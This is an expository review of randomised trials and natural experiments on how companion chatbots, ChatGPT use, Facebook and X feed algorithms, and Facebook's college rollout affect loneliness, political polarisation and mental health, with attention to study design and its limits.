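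In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups showed no significant difference in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships.

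With about 78 people in each group, a simple trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is around 0.45 SD or larger. The result is therefore compatible with both the harm that Zhao and colleagues found and a benefit of the same size, but it is evidence against very large effects over three weeks.

The Replika group did score higher on a "desire to socially connect" after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But the questions ask whether someone wants or needs company, support or somebody to talk to right now, so a high score could equally mean that participants felt they lacked these things. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey were still using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group who were still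 playing. This is mild evidence that companion chatbots aren't unusually habit-forming, at least for people who were paid to try one.

### A correlation inside an experiment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a way to chat (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open). They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

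The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, ended the month worse off on all of them. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these links were small, with coefficients of 0.06 or less.

Both findings come from a randomised trial, but only the first is an experimental result. The trial randomly assigned whether participants typed or talked, and about what. Participants decided how long to go on, so the second finding has the same weakness as a survey.

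Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, but half the participants have a bad month, perhaps because a relationship ends. They finish 0.30 SD lonelier than the others and, because their evenings are emptier, chat for 15 minutes a day instead of five. Across the whole sample, each extra minute goes with 0.03 SD more loneliness, which looks like a harm that grows with the dose. Comparing the assigned conditions gives the right answer, zero, because random assignment spreads the bad months about evenly across the typing and talking groups. Adjusting for initial loneliness doesn't remove the correlation between use and loneliness, because the bad month came later. OpenAI also describes the link between longer use and worse outcomes as a correlation, not a causal effect. To estimate the effect of dose, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by assigning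 people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

The same caution applies to parts of the other trials. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, but people weren't randomly assigned to see it that way. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. The fall itself is an experimental result, because they randomised within that group too. But long-standing users differ from newer ones in other ways, so the extra years may not have caused the larger fall. The effect didn't vary with how much time people had been spending on AI each day, which doesn't fit easily with a simple dose-response relationship.

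The lack of difference between conditions also doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT itself, because every participant used it. If a daily chat had made all 981 people 0.10 SD lonelier, loneliness would have risen equally in the typing and talking groups, and the comparison would have shown no difference. Average loneliness fell very slightly over the month, but without a group that didn't use a chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT, the time of year or the attention participants received caused the fall.

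The trial did assign topics at random, and Shi and colleagues used that to study a different outcome. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues. In the group assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely moved in the non-personal group. The assigned topic changed whom people said they would confide in, even though it had no detectable effect on loneliness.

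Even this comparison may be biased. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remain in the analysis, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed daily tasks or sent too few messages. People may drop out for different reasons when discussing their feelings than when discussing something impersonal, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. One possible sign of this is that, before the trial, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would choose an AI, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of over 300. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which removes the gap itself but not any unrecorded difference behind it.

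### Four trials, four estimands

| Trial | Who | More AI | Less AI | Length | Loneliness with more AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US | Usual use after one day off | No AI assistants | 14 days | Higher by 0.10 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults in France | Daily personal conversation, any tool | Usual habits | 28 days | Higher |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults recruited online | ChatGPT, by one mode and topic | None: every group used ChatGPT | 28 days | Not measured |
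| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults recruited online | Replika, ten minutes a day | Word games | 21 days | No detectable difference |

The two trials that found an effect on loneliness agree on its direction, and so do Folk and Dunn, whose panel members felt more isolated after using chatbots more for company. But the American trial measured the effect of losing a tool for practical tasks, while the French trial measured the effect of starting to confide in a chatbot every day, so an average of the two would describe neither group. Felton found that trials of quitting can't show what joining does. The French trial comes closer to showing this, but it covers only the first month. All four trials studied adults, and none lasted longer than four weeks. Zhao and colleagues expect trials that introduce people to AI to become harder to run as the number of non-users shrinks.

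### Why AI is harder to withhold than Facebook

Meta could switch off a participant's Facebook account, but no company can switch off a participant's access to AI, because so much other software now has an assistant built in. Zhao and colleagues' extension blocked web addresses, which works for a site like ChatGPT's. But AI summaries in search results come from the search engine's own address, so blocking them this way would block the search engine too. A participant's email program may also offer to draft replies. "Fourteen days without AI" is therefore closer to 14 days without dedicated chatbots. If the built-in tools have the same effects as chatbots, the trial understates the effects of giving up AI completely.

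AI assistants are also closer substitutes for one another than social media apps are. People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, but an app like TikTok has different content. Someone who loses ChatGPT can put the same question to Claude or Gemini and get a similar answer within seconds. A trial that removed one assistant would measure little more than the inconvenience of switching, so Zhao and colleagues had to block many at once. Fréget and colleagues avoided the problem by letting people use whatever they liked, but they can't tell which products caused the harm, or whether a particular design would have avoided it.

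The product may also change while researchers are studying it. Facebook altered its feed during the years in which people ran trials on it, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, changing its tone, its memory and its willingness to discuss personal matters. People who start a 28-day trial two weeks apart might therefore get different treatments under the same brand name. Fang and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since followed with newer models, so their results may not hold for ChatGPT today. Repeating a trial with a newer model would help, as Shi and colleagues did with their five-minute conversations, using GPT-4o in the autumn of 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the following spring. Repeating a trial of a month's daily use would take longer and cost more, and another model might be released before it ended.

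## Experiments on the feed and political polarisation

Allcott and colleagues ran their 2020 trial mainly to find out how Facebook and Instagram affect politics, and in particular whether they increase polarisation. Researchers have studied that question both by taking people off a platform and by changing what it shows them.

### How surveys measure polarisation

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own side 80 and the other side 25 has a gap of 55. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, averaged three gaps, in how people rated each party's supporters, its candidates and how smart its members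 are. They left out independents who lean towards neither party.

Issue polarisation concerns opinions. To measure it, Allcott and colleagues asked people about eight issues, including immigration, policing and mask requirements, and scored each answer so that a higher number meant a view more typical of the person's own party.

Both measures record the distance between two groups. If everyone moved equally far to the right on immigration, Republicans' issue scores would rise, Democrats' would fall by the same amount, and the average would barely change. A study can therefore find no effect on polarisation even when opinions have shifted a lot.

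Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, which gives a rough scale for judging the experiments.

### What leaving Facebook did to politics

The main experimental evidence that Facebook divides Americans comes from a 2018 trial in which participants left the platform for four weeks before the midterm elections. Issue polarisation fell by 0.10 SD among those who left. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

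The 2020 trial was more than ten times as large as the 2018 trial and found smaller effects. Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030 SD, but neither result is significant after adjusting for the number of tests. On issue polarisation, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. They suggest that the results may differ because a presidential election exposes people to politics whether or not they use Facebook, or because the two trials asked about different issues. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the 2018 trial was so much smaller.

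Allcott and colleagues describe the 2020 effects on polarisation as close to zero, which is fair for any one person. At the national rate, though, 0.031 SD is about a year and a half of growth in polarisation, and the confidence interval for Facebook extends to 0.062 SD, or about three years. The trial is good evidence against a large effect on individuals, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would matter if it applied to everybody.

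Some other political outcomes changed more. People who left Facebook took part in politics less (by 0.167 SD), mainly because they posted about it less and signed fewer online petitions. They also knew less about recent news (by 0.098 SD), though they may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent. Turnout didn't change detectably.

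People who left Facebook reported slightly fewer net votes for Donald Trump, equivalent to about 1.2 percentage points of the two-party vote in the sample. The result (p = 0.015, q = 0.076) missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, and it may well be noise. But a real effect of that size would decide a close election, and a trial of nearly 20,000 people was not quite large enough to establish it.

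### Whom people meet offline

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, asked users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. Leaving lowered users' regard for other ethnic groups by 0.24 SD relative to those who stayed, although the researchers had expected it to make them feel warmer.

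Asimovic and colleagues suggest that the result depends on what replaced Facebook. Participants most often reported spending the extra time with friends and family, and many of their conversations that week would have been about the war. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, Facebook may be the only place where residents hear from members of other groups.

A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose one in ten of the people a woman hears from on Facebook belongs to another group, and she starts spending ten hours with people nearby instead of on Facebook. If she lives in a village with no members of that group, her contact with it falls from one hour to none. If she lives in a city where three in ten people belong to it, her contact rises from one hour to three. If contact makes people friendlier, leaving Facebook would make her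 less friendly towards the group in the village and more friendly in the city.

To test the idea, the researchers used census data to divide participants' towns into a more ethnically mixed half and a less mixed half. Leaving Facebook lowered regard for other groups in the less mixed towns, as predicted, but had no effect in the more mixed towns, where regard was predicted to rise. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Only 353 of the 556 people they randomised finished the study, and more dropped out of the group that left Facebook.

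*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023), a preregistered study in Cyprus, found that deactivating Facebook had no overall effect on ethnic attitudes. As in Bosnia, the effect varied with how mixed people's offline networks were, but only among participants studied in 2021.

Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, tested another explanation, that Facebook might affect hostility between parties and between ethnic groups differently. During the 2022 French presidential election they paid people to leave Facebook, and measured their feelings about parties and about citizens of North African and sub-Saharan African background. Neither kind of polarisation changed. Compliance was uncertain, since only 38% of one group that was supposed to be off Facebook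 reported never checking it, and the estimates don't adjust for non-compliance.

| Trial | Time off Facebook | Effect of leaving on division |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Four weeks | Issue polarisation down 0.10 SD; affective down 0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | One week | Regard for other ethnic groups down 0.24 SD |
| United States, 2020 | Six weeks, against one | Affective polarisation down 0.03 SD (not significant) |
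| France, 2022 | About three weeks | No detectable change |
| Cyprus | One week | No detectable change overall |

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their result with those of the earlier trials in the United States and Bosnia and found an average effect centred on zero. But if the direction of the effect depends on local conditions, that average could combine real effects in opposite directions, and it wouldn't predict what would happen in any particular country.

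### Changing the feed and keeping the platform

Leaving Facebook removes friends' photographs, news, arguments and the ranking algorithm all at once. In a feed experiment, people stay on the platform and researchers change only how it selects or orders posts. Posts that the algorithm predicts a user will react to normally appear first. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment estimates the effect of one ranking compared with another for a person who keeps using the platform while everyone else's feed stays the same.

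Meta ran several such experiments with academics around the 2020 election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a randomly chosen group of consenting users to chronological feeds from late September to late December. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

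The chronological feed cut the time participants spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Those who had it spent 37% more time there than the average American user, while those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. On Facebook, the chronological feed also cut uncivil posts by almost half but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. After three months, it had not significantly reduced affective or issue polarisation.

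*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the "echo chamber" theory, that people become more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. Meta's software predicted each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. For a random half of the 23,377 people in the analysis, the experiment moved posts from every friend, page and group on their own side lower in the feed. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because most of the replacements came from sources in the middle. When people saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than before.

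None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. One reason may be that the experiment changed participants' exposure to politics only slightly. The control group saw about 267 posts a day, and for the median American user about 7% of posts are political, of which just over half come from like-minded sources. If participants were typical, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day, during an election that people also followed on television and discussed in person. Nyhan and colleagues also note that for ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

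The other experiments from the project point the same way:

- Removing reshared posts cut untrustworthy content on Facebook by 30.6% and lowered news knowledge, but didn't significantly affect polarisation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.
- Removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.
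- Cutting content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026).

This is strong evidence that changing one adult's feed for a few months before an election does little to that person's political attitudes. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on a society of everyone having an algorithmic feed, because participants with a chronological feed still read posts by politicians and newspapers that had spent years learning what the algorithm promotes.

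### Emergency changes during the experiment

The control group in the chronological-feed study was supposed to get Facebook as usual. But outside researchers Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, intended to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them.

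Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often users viewed news links. After election day, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. They argue that because this drop overlapped with the experiment, readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the study, it would have been roughly 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, almost halfway through, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The algorithm probably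 still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. This addresses the general point that Facebook's algorithm in late 2020 was one of many possible algorithms. But readers would not learn from it that the algorithm changed partway through the experiment, and that part of the criticism stands.

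The null result on attitudes is less vulnerable to this criticism. If cutting misinformation sources by 70% did not change attitudes, a 24% change in the control group's feed is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that other results might not hold under a different algorithm. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes later changes, after which users saw less news, so the feed that participants had in 2020 no longer exists. The direction of an effect may also depend on timing. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated chronological feed lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months.

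### What the partnership with Meta allowed

The academics had considerable independence. Nyhan and colleagues set out the terms, which were the same across the project:

- The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text of the papers, and controlled decisions about analysing the data.
- They registered the plan publicly before the data were available.
- Meta could not block publication and had no right to approve papers beforehand.
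- Meta did not pay the academics.

Some of the authors were Meta employees, and the two sides worked on the analysis code together.

These terms protect against a company burying or softening a result. They don't give academics knowledge of the product. Meta's own software classified users as liberal or conservative, and Meta's engineers carried out the treatments. Most importantly, only Meta knew what the control group was receiving from week to week. Bagchi and colleagues write that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. They add that a company could in principle adjust its algorithm to look good while researchers were studying it. They give no evidence that Meta did so in 2020, when it had an obvious other reason to act, but nobody outside the company could have checked at the time. Researchers register their plans in advance, whereas platforms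 don't register changes to their algorithms. (A later section proposes a log of product versions.)

Companies can also run experiments that outsiders can't. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a holdout group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The experiment measured what people saw, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

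### Experiments on X without the company's help

Two teams have since found ways to experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without its cooperation, and both found political effects.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds for a week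 and added more of them to others'. Each treatment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts finished 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more finished 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to about three years of the national trend. Both results are only just significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036), but they point in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, and ratings collected inside the feed during the week show the same pattern. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

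The effects were about the same size in both experiments, even though the extension pushed down an average of 85 flagged posts a day in one and added about 11 a day in the other. People may stop responding after the first few hostile posts, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show a difference. It's also unclear how long the effects last, since the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

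This result is closer to Meta's null results than it looks. In the 2020 trial, the confidence interval for the effect of leaving Facebook also extended to three years of the trend in polarisation, although the two scales aren't identical. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to make people hostile, whereas Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed, which reduces some harmful content but adds more of another kind.

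*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm itself. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

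| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 SD | −0.055 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 SD | +0.035 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 SD | 0.000 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 SD | +0.007 SD (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 SD | +0.017 SD (not significant) |
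| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 SD (not significant) | +0.002 SD (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. If it had, the combined figure in the last column would be about −0.12, and the estimate is precise enough to rule that out.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. Users who were new to it began following conservative activists. Someone who later switches to a chronological feed still follows those accounts, and so still sees their posts.

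This is experimental evidence for the difference between joining and quitting that Felton described. Meta's chronological-feed study switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, so its null result doesn't rule out an effect when they started using it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiment. But the X result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had the same effect. X has a different owner and different users, and the effects came mainly from Republicans and independents. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also respond differently to an algorithm from people who hadn't. The asymmetry remained after the X researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but they say that unrecorded differences could still contribute to it.

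Working without X also had drawbacks. The team had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stuck to their assigned feed (85% said they had), and the main finding rests on about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed. Meta's experiments had exact records and far more participants.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation, so a study that measured only polarisation would have missed the shift in opinions on Ukraine and Trump.

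### One conversation and one shared model

To test whether a chatbot can change political opinions, researchers usually assign people at random to discuss an issue with it, then compare their views with those of a control group. This gives a sound estimate of the effect of one conversation on one person. If a few AI models become a common source of political advice, the society-wide effect depends on how many people get their advice from the same models, which such a trial doesn't measure.

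Suppose, with invented numbers, that every source of advice has a slight slant, which moves its users' support for some policy by a typical amount $\sigma$ of one percentage point, in a random direction. If the population is spread evenly over $K$ independent sources, their slants partly cancel, and the typical shift in national opinion is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With 100 sources that is 0.1 points, but if everyone uses one model, it is the full point. A persuasion trial of that model would give the same estimate whether it had 1% of the market or all of it.

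Spillovers could make the difference larger or smaller. A trial participant goes back to friends who haven't had the conversation, and their disagreement may gradually weaken the effect. If her friends have all consulted the same model, they may repeat its view to her. But a slant that reaches everyone is easier for journalists and rival parties to notice and answer.

The experiments on X suggest two further difficulties. A slant that everyone is exposed to might shift opinion without widening the gap between the parties, so researchers would need to track the opinions themselves. And removing a slant from a model that people have used for years might change nothing, even if the slant shaped their views when they started. Researchers could avoid the second problem by studying people as they first gain access. To capture the effect of shared exposure, they would need to compare whole populations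 that got the technology at different times.

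## Staggered rollouts of Facebook and fast internet

Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time, and most students at each college joined almost at once. This was a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control gave some groups access before others. For a few semesters, the colleges still waiting for Facebook provide an estimate of what would have happened without it at the colleges that already had it. Economists have used the uneven arrival of broadband and mobile internet in a similar way.

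### Comparing two changes

Researchers usually analyze these rollouts with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that gained access with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. Suppose College A gets a new product in the autumn of 2004 and College B gets it later. Each spring, both colleges ask their students whether they have been severely depressed in the past year.

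| Students saying yes | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A (gets the product in between) | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| College B (still without it) | 25% | 27% | +2 points |
| Gap between them | 5 points | 7 points | +2 points |

College A's students got worse by four points and College B's by two, so subtracting College B's change from College A's leaves an effect of two points. Looking only at College A would put the harm at four points, but College B's students got worse without the product, so something else, perhaps a poor job market, was probably affecting both colleges. Comparing the two colleges only in 2005 would put the harm at seven points, but five of those points were there before the product arrived.

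With hundreds of colleges and many surveys, researchers do the same subtraction with a regression:

$$Y_{ict} = \alpha_c + \delta_t + \beta F_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

$Y_{ict}$ is the answer of student $i$ at college $c$ in survey $t$. The college effect $\alpha_c$ is that college's usual level, and the time effect $\delta_t$ is the change all colleges share. $F_{ct}$ is 1 if the college has the product at that time and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{ict}$ covers everything else about the student. In the table, $\alpha$ is 30 for College A and 25 for College B, $\delta$ is 0 in 2004 and 2 in 2005, and $\beta$, the effect of the product, is 2.

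The answer is right only if College A would also have risen by two points without the product. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe whether it holds, so researchers look at earlier years. If College A had already been rising by four points a year and College B by two, the product probably did nothing. If both had been rising at the same rate, the assumption is more believable, though something else could still have affected College A in the same autumn.

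The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or percentages. College B's rise from 25% to 27% is an 8% increase. If the job market had raised depression by 8% everywhere, College A would have reached 32.4% without the product, and the effect would be 1.6 points instead of two. The two calculations agree only when the colleges start at the same level.

### Facebook at 775 colleges

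In the best-known study of this kind, *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin first worked out when Facebook had opened at each of 775 colleges. Earlier research had recorded the dates for the first 100. For the rest, they used an internet archive's copies of Facebook's front page, which then listed the colleges with access. The copies were on average a day and a half apart, so the dates are accurate to within a couple of days.

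They then combined the dates with the National College Health Assessment, a survey that American colleges could choose to run each semester. They used 17 rounds, from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses. To protect the colleges' privacy, the association that owns the survey matched the two datasets and told the researchers only the semester in which each college got Facebook. This gave four groups of colleges, one for each semester from spring 2004 to autumn 2005. Surveyed colleges missing from the list of dates went into the last group.

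The survey had no question about Facebook, so the researchers compared students whose college had access to it with students whose college didn't, whether or not they had joined. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, and in early 2006 nearly three-quarters of users logged in every day.

To avoid picking convenient outcomes, they combined every question about recent mental health into one index, where a higher score means worse health. They also gave more than 500 students both these questions and a standard depression questionnaire, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.66.

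| What the regression allows for | Effect of Facebook on poor mental health | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the four groups, and between surveys | 0.137 SD | 0.040 |
| The same, plus students' traits and the college's region | 0.124 SD | 0.022 |
| Differences between individual colleges, plus students' traits | 0.085 SD | 0.033 |
| The same, plus a separate straight-line trend for each group | 0.077 SD | 0.032 |

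Different colleges ran the survey in different years, so the researchers prefer the third estimate, which compares each college with itself. That estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15 SD.

Braghieri and colleagues estimate that an effect of 0.085 SD is about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health, and about 84% of the gap between students with and without credit card debt. On the standard questionnaires, it corresponds to two more students in every hundred with depression, on a baseline of 25, and two more with an anxiety disorder, on a baseline of 16. The share of students who said that depression, anxiety or seasonal low mood had hurt their academic work rose by three percentage points, from 13%.

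Some students were harmed more than others. The researchers used traits such as age, sex and race to predict who was most prone to mental illness. In the most susceptible fifth of students, depression diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use all rose after Facebook arrived. Across all students, the increases in all three were too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a whole campus shows

When Facebook arrived at a college, it reached nearly everybody's friends at the same time, unlike a trial that pays individuals to quit, and the survey included students who never joined. The 0.085 SD therefore includes both the effect of each student's own use and spillover within the college. It also measures the effect of joining, which Felton says is what the argument about teenagers concerns, over up to several semesters instead of a few weeks. And in 2004 there were few similar sites to switch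 to, whereas people who left Instagram in the 2020 trial used other apps.

In principle, comparing this estimate with a trial of individuals could show how large the spillover is. Suppose a student's own use and her peers' use each add to her distress, and that 85% of students join. Then the average effect on the campus is 0.85 times the sum of the two harms, so the sum is 0.085 ÷ 0.85, or 0.10 SD. If her own use adds 0.06 SD, the harm measured in the Facebook part of the 2020 trial, her peers' use adds 0.04 SD.

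This calculation is very rough because it combines college students joining in 2004 with adults leaving in 2020. It's also imprecise, since even if the 0.06 were exact, the confidence interval for the campus effect would allow anything from a small benefit of peers' use (0.04 SD) to a harm of 0.12 SD, twice that of a student's own use. The interval does exclude a peer effect as large as the 0.20 SD in the earlier invented example, at least for early Facebook and over a few semesters.

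Braghieri and colleagues lean towards a small spillover. They found an effect on severe depression of 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD effect on feeling depressed that the 2018 trial found when individuals left Facebook. They consider this consistent with most of the harm coming from a student's own use, but warn that the two studies differ in many ways. They also calculate that if Facebook had harmed only the students who didn't join, the effect on them would have to be an implausible 0.57 SD.

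The design can also detect spillover only within a college. If students with Facebook affected friends at colleges still waiting for it, outcomes there would have worsened too, and the estimated effect would be too small. This was probably a minor problem, because early Facebook mostly connected students at the same college. Any change across the whole country, such as newspapers covering different stories because of social media, would be absorbed by the time effect $\delta_t$ and left out of the estimate.

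### Evidence for social comparison

Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook harmed students mainly by giving them more chances to compare themselves unfavourably with others. Part of their evidence is that the effect was larger among students who lived off campus, and so probably missed more of its social life, and among those with credit card debt. It also seemed larger among students who had jobs, were overweight or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, though these differences were not individually reliable.

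After Facebook arrived, students thought that their fellow students drank more, and this belief changed most among those living off campus. Their reports of their own drinking changed much less. Their guesses about other students' drinking didn't become more accurate, and on one measure they became less accurate. Students seem to have treated party photographs and boasts as representative of college life. Their beliefs about drug use, which rarely appeared on profiles, didn't change.

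This shows quite convincingly that Facebook changed what students believed about one another. It's less clear that the beliefs caused the distress, since students off campus or in debt differ from others in many ways. The researchers tested some other explanations and found that Facebook had no significant effect on drug use, relationships, sexual assault or whether the internet distracted students from their work.

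They also considered whether Facebook had only made students more willing to admit to mental illness. If so, fewer students should have skipped the questions about it, and reports of eating disorders, which also carry stigma, should have risen, but neither happened.

### A quarter of the national trend?

The share of American college students reporting severe depression in the past year rose by about 12.15 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival raised it by 2.96 points. They divide the second figure by the first to estimate that Facebook explains 24% of the increase. This relies on the strong assumptions that students used Facebook about as much in later years as in 2004–2005, that its effect stayed the same, and that the harm did not build up with years of use.

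Their results cast doubt on the last assumption. In the spring of 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had been able to use Facebook for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. The researchers used such differences to compare lengths of exposure, and found that the harm grew with exposure. Students with five semesters of access were about 32% more likely to have a recent diagnosis of depression, and about 50% more likely to be in therapy for it, than they would have been without Facebook. The 24% figure is too low if the harm kept growing, but too high if students learned to discount what they saw.

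A constant effect also can't explain why depression among teenagers rose from the early 2010s, because nearly all of the 2.96 points would have appeared by 2006, when almost every college had Facebook. Social media could explain that rise only if the harm grew, either because people had used it for longer or because the product changed. The rollout provides little evidence about either beyond the first few semesters.

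### Harvard and the community colleges

The most careful criticism is *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Dean Eckles, who has worked for both Facebook and Twitter, calls the study a promising approach compared with most research on social media, but isn't convinced by the result. His main objection is that Facebook didn't open at colleges in a random order. It started at Harvard, moved to other elite universities and reached community colleges much later. It also seems to have opened sooner at colleges where rivals might appear.

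Before Facebook existed, students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last group, by about as much as the effect the study reports. $\alpha_c$ removes a constant gap, but students who differ this much at the start may also respond differently to other changes between 2004 and 2006, including other new internet services. If those changes affected mental health in proportion to how bad it already was, as in the 8% example, the estimated effect of Facebook would include part of the difference they caused.

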